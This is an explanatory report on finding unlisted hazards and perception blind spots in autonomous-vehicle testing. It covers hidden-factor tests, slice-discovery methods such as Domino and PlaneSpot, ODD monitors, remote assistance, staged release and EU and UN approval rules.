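Google DeepMind unveiled Genie 4, a world model, on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, and Google DeepMind says it simulates collisions accurately. But according to TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, details still drift, objects abruptly change or vanish, and a model can show a convincing ball rolling downhill without having learned any physics.

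If a simulated pedestrian disappears before the car arrives, a safety test that should have ended in a collision records a pass. A simulator that drops people once they are hidden from view also could not test a repair to the Waymo software that did not retain a hidden police officer's signal.

### Hiding factors on purpose

Testers can check directly whether a method can go beyond its parameters by hiding some factors from it. They start with a simulated car and a set of factors they have already shown to cause failures, then remove some of these from everything the method receives, including its parameter list, data columns, rules and instructions. The method runs with a fixed budget, and judges count how many of the hidden factors it finds, without knowing which method made each proposal. The judges must agree beforehand on how specific a proposal has to be, so that "bad weather" does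 not count as finding standing water. Testers should also hide some harmless factors, because a method that flags everything is of little use.

The outcome is clear without a trial for several of the methods above. A search over routes and speeds at one dry intersection will not recover any of the hidden road conditions, and a grammar will not recover words that the testers deleted. A network with a noisy node will not identify the hidden factors, but testers can compare the probability it leaves for unlisted causes with the known share of failures that the hidden factors cause. They can also prompt a world model for 1,000 crossings without mentioning the weather and count how many of the streets are wet.

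Language models and human experts would probably recover some factors, but a small test would give only a rough estimate of how many. If a method recovers 8 of 12 hidden factors, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 35% to 90%. With 33 of 50 it narrows to roughly 51% to 79%, so a useful test needs dozens of hidden factors. The factors may also appear in a language model's training data. A model trained in 2026 could name stopped school buses because newspapers had covered them. Testers can reduce this problem by using a company's unpublished incidents, or events that happened after the model's training data ended.

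Birkemeyer and colleagues suggest a related check called mutation testing, in which engineers plant errors in the driving software and see whether a set of scenarios exposes them. For example, they could delete a rule that slows the car on wet roads. If every scenario passes both with and without the rule, the set contains no wet-road scenario in which the car needs the rule to pass.

Some published experiments come close to the hidden-factor test. Balasubramanian and colleagues withheld classes of traffic from their classifier, Adee and colleagues recovered a condition missing from their network, and Poon and colleagues checked testers' lists for missing categories. But in each case the supplied material contained the missing item, whereas a generator in the full test would have to produce it.

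Even a good score would probably overstate how well the method finds unknown factors, because testers can hide only factors that somebody knows, and those are likely to be easier to think of. Testers could avoid part of this bias by freezing a company's list of factors on a certain date, letting the method add to it using only material from before that date, and checking two years later which of the factors behind new incidents it had named.

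## How are unsuspected error patterns in a learned model found?

Engineers can also miss a factor because it matters only to the car's software. Suppose a camera program detects nearly every pedestrian but misses most of those carrying an open umbrella. A tyre engineer would have no reason to list umbrellas as a hazard, because they don't affect grip or braking. Umbrellas are dangerous only because of what the program learned, so engineers have to look for such factors in the program's errors.

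In machine learning, an "unknown unknown" is an input on which a model is confident but wrong. If the model is wrong with low confidence, the input is a "known unknown", because the low confidence serves as a warning. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly in these pictures, so the program may ignore noses and whiskers. It would then confidently label white dogs as cats. White dogs are a blind spot if the developers don't know that the program gets them wrong.

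In ISO 21448's terms, the white coat is a triggering condition. Abrecht and colleagues note that very different triggering conditions can lead a perception network to the same wrong output, and that each may need a different remedy. Besides a list of missed pedestrians, engineers therefore need to know what those pedestrians have in common.

### How an average hides a blind spot

Suppose developers test the camera program on 10,000 images of pedestrians, and 100 of them show someone with an open umbrella.

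| Images | Number | Missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open umbrella | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| No umbrella | 9,900 | 140 | 1.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

The developers see an error rate of 2%. If the next version misses 80 people without umbrellas instead of 140, the overall rate falls to 1.4%, but the program still misses 60 of the 100 people with umbrellas. Training has the same weakness. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard training gives every example equal weight, although some errors are much more dangerous than others.

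If somebody had tagged the images with "umbrella", the developers could calculate the 60% error rate on those images directly. Without the tag, they would have to look through the 200 errors and notice that 60 of them show umbrellas. That might be easy with 60 examples, but if the test set had only 10 umbrellas and the program missed six, the pattern would be easy to overlook.

### Paying people to find confident errors

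Checking a random sample of a model's answers is inefficient when the important errors are rare. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, discusses a program that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the program classifies 95% of each kind of page correctly, it lets through about one hateful page for every 20,000 pages it examines. A person who checked 20,000 random pages would find about one such page and about 1,000 harmless pages that the program had blocked.

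The researchers instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit pages that the program would get wrong. The task took several attempts to design. At first, workers received one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error, but they had to wait for other people to judge their pages, so they couldn't tell which ideas worked. Once workers could see the program's verdict immediately, they mostly submitted harmless pages that it had blocked, because these were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and disputing every verdict.

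In the final design, the researchers split the task by type of error and made the reward proportional to the program's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents for a page that the program misclassified with complete certainty. The researchers compared the results with a standard check for both the hate speech program and a similar one for adult content. In the standard check, reviewers examine equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence.

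| Program | Errors in the standard check | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

These percentages probably overstate how well the workers did. They saw how the program had classified a page before submitting it, and the comparison leaves out the pages they looked at and discarded. The type of error they found is stronger evidence. In a quarter of these errors, the program had classified the page as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the standard check were near misses.

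The pages the workers found also formed patterns. A new model trained only on these pages could tell objectionable ones from harmless ones in that set fairly accurately, which would be unlikely if the pages were unrelated oddities. It did badly on the errors from the standard check, so the two methods found different weaknesses.

Workers in Beat the Machine could submit any page on the web, so the developers' own data did not limit them. Google's public challenge in 2021 was more restricted, because participants looked for confident errors within an existing collection of photographs, using 24 labels, according to Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021). A driving version of Beat the Machine would let people take a camera into the street, or stage scenes on a track, and pay them for every pedestrian the software missed.

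People looking for a model's errors may need a hint about where to start. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes learning readable rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident answers, then asking workers to find cases where those rules fail. If a rule for the camera program were "no visible head or shoulders, so no pedestrian", a worker might well think of a pedestrian hidden by an umbrella.

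### Choosing which inputs to check

Developers who already have many unlabelled recordings can let an algorithm choose which ones a person should check. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed one for any model that gives an answer and a confidence. The developers choose an answer that would be costly if wrong, such as "no pedestrian", and keep only the inputs that received it with high confidence. The algorithm then works in five steps:

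1. It lists candidate patterns, each a short combination of feature values, such as "dark and raining".
2. It selects patterns until they cover every input. It prefers short patterns that cover many inputs, and groups whose members resemble one another and received similar confidence scores.
3. A person checks one input from each group.
4. For each group, the algorithm adds the share of errors found so far to a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for groups with fewer checks. The person checks a random input from the group with the highest total.
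5. The person and the algorithm repeat step 4 until the budget for checks runs out.

Steps 3 to 5 are a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") because a gambler has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and one that might pay better.

Suppose a person has found 8 errors in 20 inputs from group A and 2 errors in 10 inputs from group B. The person adds a bonus to each group's error rate and next checks the group with the higher total. A common formula for the bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of checks and n is the number of checks in the group. The bonus is 0.58 for A and 0.82 for B, so the totals are 0.98 and 1.02. The person checks group B next, even though A has had twice the error rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues also give older results less weight as a group runs out of unchecked inputs, because its remaining errors may become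 scarcer.

Researchers tested the method on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, using a program trained only on black dogs and non-black cats. The method often chose groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the program mistook for cats. It chose white cats less often, because the program had seen them in training. It did better than checking images at random, checking the answers the program was least confident about, or checking the images least similar to the training data.

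The method assumes that errors are concentrated in certain groups and that the available features can describe those groups. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without such features, no algorithm could do better than blind search.

One search algorithm receives the same reward for every error it finds, whether or not it is a new kind of error, so it tends to return to a group where it has already found many. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, ran it on an image classifier trained without pictures of black cats. The first five errors it found looked very similar, and most were photographs of tabby cats near a cage.

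Bansal and Weld instead reward an error for how much it reveals about the other inputs:

coverage = Σ (confidence in x) × (similarity of x to the nearest error found),

where the sum runs over all inputs x. Suppose 100 images show people with umbrellas, 100 show people in wheelchairs, and the program is fully confident about all of them. The person finds an umbrella error with a similarity of 0.5 to each of the other umbrella images, and of zero to the wheelchair images. Coverage is then about 50. A second umbrella error that raises the similarity to 0.6 adds only 10, while a wheelchair error with a similarity of 0.5 to its own group adds 50.

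The search starts from the assumption that less confident answers are more likely to be wrong. For each unchecked input, the algorithm multiplies the estimated probability of an error by the coverage the error would add. A person checks the input with the highest product, and the algorithm updates the probability for similar inputs before choosing the next input.

On four datasets, three of text and one of images, this search achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit algorithm. It reached 48% to 74% of the coverage of a search given the location of every error in advance. The comparison with the bandit algorithm favours Bansal and Weld's search, because the bandit algorithm had a different goal. Checking the model's least confident answers also gave better coverage than the bandit algorithm.

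Coverage is the better goal for engineers who want new test parameters, since 50 errors of one kind may lead to only one parameter. But coverage weights errors in common situations more heavily than errors in rare ones. Abrecht and colleagues warn that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent, milder one. A team working on cars would therefore have to add a weight for severity.

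### Grouping errors automatically

Developers of perception software often have test images in which people have marked every pedestrian. The developers know which pedestrians the program missed, but not what those cases have in common. Researchers call the search for groups of similar missed cases slice discovery, where a slice is a set of inputs that share a property.

The methods start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network calculates for each image so that similar images have similar lists. Each image is then a point in space, and a blind spot should appear as a region with many errors.

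d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, take the embedding from the last hidden layer of the model they are testing. Their algorithm places a ball in this space, with points near the centre counting more than points near the edge. It moves and resizes the ball to make the average error inside as high as possible. The ball must contain at least a set share of the data, 2% for images, since it could otherwise shrink to the few worst cases. The algorithm then discounts the errors it has found and searches for another region.

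One test of this method used a program that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The first region the method found consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the program consistently classified as negative because it had learned only from English sentences. The method found this pattern even though the dataset had no label for language. The reviews with the largest individual errors were less informative, because most of them had a star rating that contradicted the text.

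Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use a separate network that learned from images paired with text, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" get similar embeddings. Domino works in three steps:

1. It calculates an embedding for every image.
2. It clusters the images by embedding, correct label and the model's answer, so that a cluster tends to contain similar images with the same kind of error.
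3. It averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and selects the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

The third step gives the developers a description in words, but Domino can only pick it from a list of phrases prepared in advance. If "umbrella" is not on the list, Domino will pick something else.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot. Like the Spotlight, PlaneSpot uses the tested model's own embedding, but it compresses the embedding to two numbers per image. It adds the model's confidence as a third number, clusters the images, and ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so a large group with many errors comes before a tiny one. A person still has to work out what the images in each cluster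 share.

### Tests with planted blind spots

To measure how many blind spots a method misses, developers must already know all of them. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, a model did worse on at least one known group of examples. Their method, Domino, identified the group in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and the first phrase it produced for the group was the correct name in about 35%. The researchers warned that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, because a model might still fail on groups the tool had not found.

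A model in such a test may also have blind spots that nobody planted, which makes the score harder to interpret. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which generates simple images of coloured shapes and trains a model to report whether an image contains a square. They planted a blind spot by mislabelling every training image that had a certain combination of features, such as both a square and a circle. Because they controlled every feature that could vary, they knew the complete set of blind spots.

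They created 100 such models with one to three blind spots each. They then repeated the experiment with photographs of animals and everyday objects from COCO, a large public collection. The table shows the average share of planted blind spots that each method found.

| Method | Generated shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
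| Barlow, an earlier method | 43% | 9% |

The drop is larger than it looks, because the researchers used a more lenient standard for the photographs. With the shapes, at least 80% of the images in a group had to belong to the blind spot, and the groups that met this threshold had to contain at least 80% of the blind spot between them. With the photographs, both thresholds were 50%.

These scores are out of date because image models have changed a lot since 2022, but the reasons for the failures are more likely to carry over to newer tools. All the methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had several of them, and they often merged two or more into one group. Most were also worse at finding blind spots defined by many features. A car's perception software probably has many narrow blind spots, which is the hardest case for these methods. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether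 blind spots that arise naturally behave like those they planted with wrong labels.

### Do the groups help people predict failures?

Even if a method finds the right images, a person can misinterpret them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs processed by a model that detects objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the students saw 20 photographs and described where they thought the model did badly, without knowing which method had produced the group.

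The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check. Descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

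A student's description that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Plumb and colleagues explain how a description can fit the photographs and still be wrong. Suppose a model recognises 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may collect the other 10%, and anyone who sees only these will conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

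People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. One group clearly showed broccoli on pizza, but most were more ambiguous. The study was small, with 15 students and five kinds of object. None of the students was an expert in the subject of the images, and an engineer who has worked on pedestrian detection for years might do better.

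Vision-language models, which take images as input and produce text, can write a description of an error pattern instead of choosing one from a list. A fluent description can still be wrong, so developers need to test it on new images. Mobileye's Meteor, which suggests common causes for a driving model's failures, includes such a test.

### What the data and the embedding leave out

Slice discovery can find errors under a condition only if the test data contains that condition. If none of the 10,000 images shows an umbrella, there are no umbrella errors to group, and the program's 2% error rate doesn't measure how it performs on images with umbrellas. Similarly, novelty detection in traffic recordings can find only situations that were recorded.

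The labels must also be right. If a person in front of a low sun is so hard to see that both the program and the annotator miss them, the label matches the program's wrong answer and the image counts as a success. Developers could reduce this problem by checking the labels against a second sensor, such as lidar.

The embedding also has to represent the condition. If the image network produces nearly the same numbers for people with and without umbrellas, the 60 errors will be scattered among thousands of successes, and no clustering algorithm can separate them. Using an embedding from the tested model is therefore risky, because the model may have failed by never learning the distinction. In tests with trained models, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that such embeddings did worse than those from separate networks, though the gap was much smaller when the model had learned to rely on a misleading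 clue.

A separate network will also represent some features poorly. One trained on captions will represent things people tend to mention, such as snow or umbrellas, better than a slight camera tilt. Plumb and colleagues found that methods with separate networks were more sensitive to which features defined the blind spot. Developers can therefore run the search with several embeddings and compare the groups, but no embedding will capture a property that leaves no trace in the image, such as worn tyres.

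### From a group of errors to a test parameter

Suppose a slice discovery method finds a group of pedestrians that the model missed, most of them carrying umbrellas in the rain. The developers cannot tell from this group alone whether the cause is the umbrella, the rain or the dark clothes people wear in bad weather. To find out, they can photograph the same people on a test track with and without umbrellas, on a dry day and in the rain. They might get these results.

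| Share of people missed | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 1% | 2% |
| Open umbrella | 58% | 61% |

The umbrella causes the program to miss people, and rain hardly matters. The developers should also look for cases that contradict this explanation, such as people with umbrellas whom the program detects. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should show people such counter-evidence, because people otherwise tend to look for examples that support what they already believe. The developers might then discover that the program misses people only when the umbrella hides the head and shoulders.

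That finding suggests that the hidden share of the head and shoulders is a better test parameter than the presence of an umbrella, because it also covers a person carrying a large box or a child on their shoulders. The simulator must reproduce the effect, so the developers must check that the program misses simulated people about as often as real ones.

They also need to work out how the errors affect driving. The camera takes many images as the car approaches a person, so a 60% error rate on single images does not mean the car hits 60% of people with umbrellas. If the errors were independent, the program would miss a person in ten images in a row only 0.6% of the time. But successive images show the same umbrella from nearly the same angle, so the program may well miss the person in all of them.

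In the pedestrian example, all 10,044 original scenarios assumed that the car brakes after half a second, so none could reveal a failure caused by such a delay. Suppose the program needs an extra second to detect a person whose head and shoulders are hidden. At 50 km/h the car needs about 33 metres to stop instead of 19. If the pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 25 km/h. Testing five settings for the hidden share of the pedestrian's body expands the grid to 50,220 scenarios, which testers can search for the combinations of speed and distance at which the delay causes a collision.

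Developers can then collect more images of people with umbrellas and retrain the program. A wrong explanation of the errors wastes effort and can do harm. Johnson and colleagues describe a team that believes its model misses stop signs in snow. The team might gather more data in snowy regions or delay the launch there, even if the model detects them as well in snow as elsewhere.

A correct explanation of an error does not guarantee a safe repair. Plumb and colleagues cite research that found that techniques for fixing one blind spot often make a model worse on others. After retraining, the developers therefore need to repeat both the search for groups of errors and the umbrella tests, because the program may now miss people it used to detect.

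## What protects against scenarios that stay unknown?

However well developers search, the cars they release will meet situations nobody listed. Some measures can limit the harm even if nobody foresaw its cause.

### Lower speeds and smaller domains

In the pedestrian example, a car at 50 km/h needs a grip of at least 0.54 to stop within 25 metres, and on dry asphalt it needs to start braking within 0.9 seconds. At 30 km/h, it stops in time with a grip as low as 0.17, or with a delay of up to 2.5 seconds on dry asphalt. The lower speed therefore protects against wet leaves, diesel, umbrellas and many other causes of low grip or late braking that nobody has named. If the car never detects the pedestrian, it still hits them, though less hard.

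Developers can also narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to certain streets or to dry weather. A smaller domain contains fewer unexpected scenarios, and regulators can set stricter requirements within it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. On urban and rural roads, a car must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h when a pedestrian who was hidden from view crosses in front of it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends those rules for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in their path.

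To test this, engineers place the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, in up to eight types of location, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. Setting a minimum size partly replaces listing everything that might be in a car park. A learned detector could still miss a larger object with an unfamiliar shape.

### Noticing that the conditions have changed

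A narrow domain protects people only if the car stays inside it. An ODD monitor checks this while the car drives. It compares values from sensors or a map with set limits and triggers a response if a value is outside its limit. The EU rules also require the car to anticipate leaving the domain, so the monitor has to react before a value reaches its limit.

The monitor needs a signal and a limit for each condition, so it can watch only conditions that somebody listed. The EU list of conditions a car must recognise includes rain and snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings, road category and geographical area. It does not include grip or standing water, although manufacturers may add them. Koopman notes that spilled liquids, oil and sand can make a road slippery in dry weather, and a monitor that watches only for rain would miss them.

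The same regulation has a default of its own in the formula that determines when a car must avoid a road user who cuts in ahead. The formula assumes that most cars can brake at 6 m/s². Braking that hard takes a grip of about 0.61, yet the requirement applies "independently of environmental conditions". On a wet road with a grip of 0.4, no car could meet it by braking alone in the hardest cases the formula covers.

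General detectors try to catch scenarios that nobody has listed. An out-of-distribution detector measures how far the current input lies from the training data, or how much several models disagree about it, and raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold. Koopman describes two kinds of input that such a detector should flag. One lies far from all the training data, such as a frozen road for a car trained only on dry and wet roads. The other lies between familiar groups, such as a damp road after the rain has stopped, which the software might treat as fully dry or fully wet.

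False alarms limit how sensitive these detectors can be. Suppose a car processes a million scenes, 100 of which are unfamiliar and dangerous. A detector that flags 95% of those and 1% of the others raises about 10,000 alarms, only 95 of them for dangerous scenes. A car that stopped at every alarm would stop too often to work as a taxi. If the developers raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, the detector misses more of the dangerous scenes.

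A detector also cannot flag something its input does not show, such as black ice that looks like ordinary asphalt. It may not flag a construction worker holding a stop sign either, because people, poles and signs are all familiar. Koopman says knowing when to ask for help is "far from a solved problem".

Another kind of monitor compares the motion the software requests with the car's actual motion. If the software requests a deceleration of 6 m/s² and the car slows at only 3 m/s², something is wrong with the road, the tyres or the brakes, and the car can reduce its speed before anyone identifies the cause. This works for causes nobody has listed, but only after the car has braked hard enough to reveal them.

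### Slowing down and stopping

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a response that is safe in most situations. The EU rules call this a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car slows to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², and warns the people around it. Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes about 24 metres and requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.41, so the manoeuvre still assumes that the road is not too slippery.

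A stopped car may drive on only after its own checks, an operator on board or a remote operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. After a crash, one of them must confirm that the car is in a safe state. If the car's own checks are enough, this rule might not have prevented the 2023 dragging accident in San Francisco, because the Cruise robotaxi's software had lost track of the pedestrian underneath it.

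Stopping can create a new danger, for example on a railway crossing, in a fast lane or in rising water. It can also delay an ambulance. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department occurred around the Tenderloin, a small district with some of the most frequent emergency calls in the country. A stop that is harmless on a quiet street can be dangerous a few blocks away, so a car's stopping strategy needs to account for its location.

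Regulators also try to limit needless stops. The EU tests check that a car does not block its lane with too many minimal risk manoeuvres or brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

### Asking a person for help

A stopped car can ask a human to work out what is going on. Koopman considers remote assistants essential for robotaxis outside tightly restricted conditions, and names four conditions for relying on them:

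1. The car has to know when to ask.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
3. The assistant needs enough time and authority to resolve it.
4. The assistant's mistakes have to be rare, because the car usually cannot correct them.

The first condition raises the detection problem again. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer must list the types of situations in which its car will request support. A request that depends on this list has the same gap as an ODD monitor.

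The third condition rules out help in an emergency. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, and a car at 50 km/h covers nearly 280 metres in 20 seconds. An assistant could not have helped the child who ran into the road in Santa Monica. Remote assistance therefore works mainly for cars that have already slowed or stopped. In the EU, a remote operator may not drive the car, and may confirm a manoeuvre the car proposes only while the car is stationary.

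The fourth condition failed in Austin, where the car received a wrong answer about a school bus. The EU rules require manufacturers to analyse mistakes and misunderstandings by remote operators, so a developer following them would have reason to test what the car does after a wrong answer.

Koopman argues that every automated vehicle incident in the news is a failure of one of the four conditions. This is nearly true by definition, since any mistake a car makes without asking for help counts as a failure to ask in time. His argument doesn't show how many of those incidents an assistant could have prevented.

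Assistance also becomes scarce when many cars encounter the same unexpected situation at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 normally requests help once per hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. That is a little over eight hours of work per hour, so 12 assistants are more than enough. If a power cut makes all 1,000 cars request help at once, the 12 assistants answer 24 requests a minute and the last car waits about 42 minutes. During the 2025 power cut in San Francisco, delays like this left Waymo cars blocking traffic. Koopman recommends that companies plan for such surges, and for earthquakes and hurricanes.

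### Releasing in stages and watching the fleet

Developers can limit the harm from an unknown scenario by exposing fewer people to it. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer may register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. The Commission is lifting this cap for self-parking cars first.

Companies can do the same with software. The Waymo update that led cars to pass stopped school buses produced roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles in a fleet that drove two million miles a week. If a company installed such an update on a tenth of that fleet, it would take about 18 weeks to have a 95% chance of at least one citation, compared with less than two weeks for the whole fleet. The expected number of violations before the first citation would be the same, but each week without a repair after that would add about 0.17 citations, compared with 1.7 for the whole fleet, and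 the company could return the affected cars to the old software.

Staged release therefore depends on someone recognising the problem. ISO 21448 requires a process for monitoring vehicles in operation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped to write, ties monitoring to a safety case. Koopman and Widen quote its definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, used to check whether a claim in this argument still holds.

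In the pedestrian example, one claim might be that the car can always brake as hard as its planner assumes. The indicator could be how many times per million kilometres a car slows less than commanded. If that number rises above the threshold, the engineers know the claim is failing before a car hits anyone, even if they have not yet thought of water. This is a good way to find omitted factors, because a list of assumptions is much shorter than a list of everything that might violate them. But the braking indicator would not have detected the school bus violations, because those cars braked normally and then drove on. Detecting them would have required a separate indicator for traffic offences.

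Regulators depend on what manufacturers report. In the EU, a manufacturer that modifies its system to address a significant new safety issue must report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios within a month, including "any previously unanticipated scenarios". This particular duty does not apply to a manufacturer that finds such a scenario but does not modify the system.

### What regulators and developers accept

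The EU rules require a manufacturer not only to pass tests but also to declare that its system is free of unreasonable risk, meaning that overall risk within the ODD is no higher than with human-driven vehicles in comparable services. The manufacturer must also show this for each safety-relevant scenario. For unlisted scenarios, the duty covers "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations. For untested conditions inside the ODD, the manufacturer must demonstrate to the approval authority that "the vehicle is safely controlled".

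The rules give an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars running 12 hours a day would need more than four and a half years, and the software could not change during that time in any way that affects the evidence. At the time of approval, the claim about overall risk therefore has to rest largely on argument.

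The UN rules are not yet in force in late 2026. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. The draft takes effect only if no more than one fifth of those countries object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

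The draft's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) expects regulators to audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions". A parallel draft for a global technical regulation requires the manufacturer to argue that any residual risk is below an unreasonable level, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The UN working group is still discussing how systems trained end to end handle unknown scenarios, as a status update from Japan on GlobalAutoRegs shows.

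*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's approach. Waymo aims to avoid unreasonable risk, and moves into new environments when its methods "support a determination of readiness". After release, it checks whether the cars still meet the metrics on which it based the approval. The decision is left to the company's judgement, and Waymo relies on monitoring to protect against whatever the review missed.

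These approaches require reasonable foresight and an acceptable overall risk, but developers don't have to show that they have found every unsafe scenario. "Reasonably foreseeable" is a vague limit, because a hazard that nobody on a test team considered may be obvious to a tyre engineer. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that the EU rules and an earlier UN regulation use human driving as the baseline, but leave it unclear how to address aspects of safety beyond accident statistics.

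### Two claims from the same clean campaign

If all 10,044 runs in the pedestrian example pass, the developers can claim that this software version stopped in time at every grid point in their simulator at its default settings, but not that the car avoids every pedestrian who steps out at least 25 metres ahead within its ODD.

A claim between these two might be that the car drives at 50 km/h only where it has evidence that the grip is at least 0.54, and slows to 30 km/h elsewhere. To support it, the developers would have to test how well the car estimates grip on real surfaces and monitor how often the brakes slow it less than expected. The 10,044 runs provide none of this evidence because they all used the same grip.
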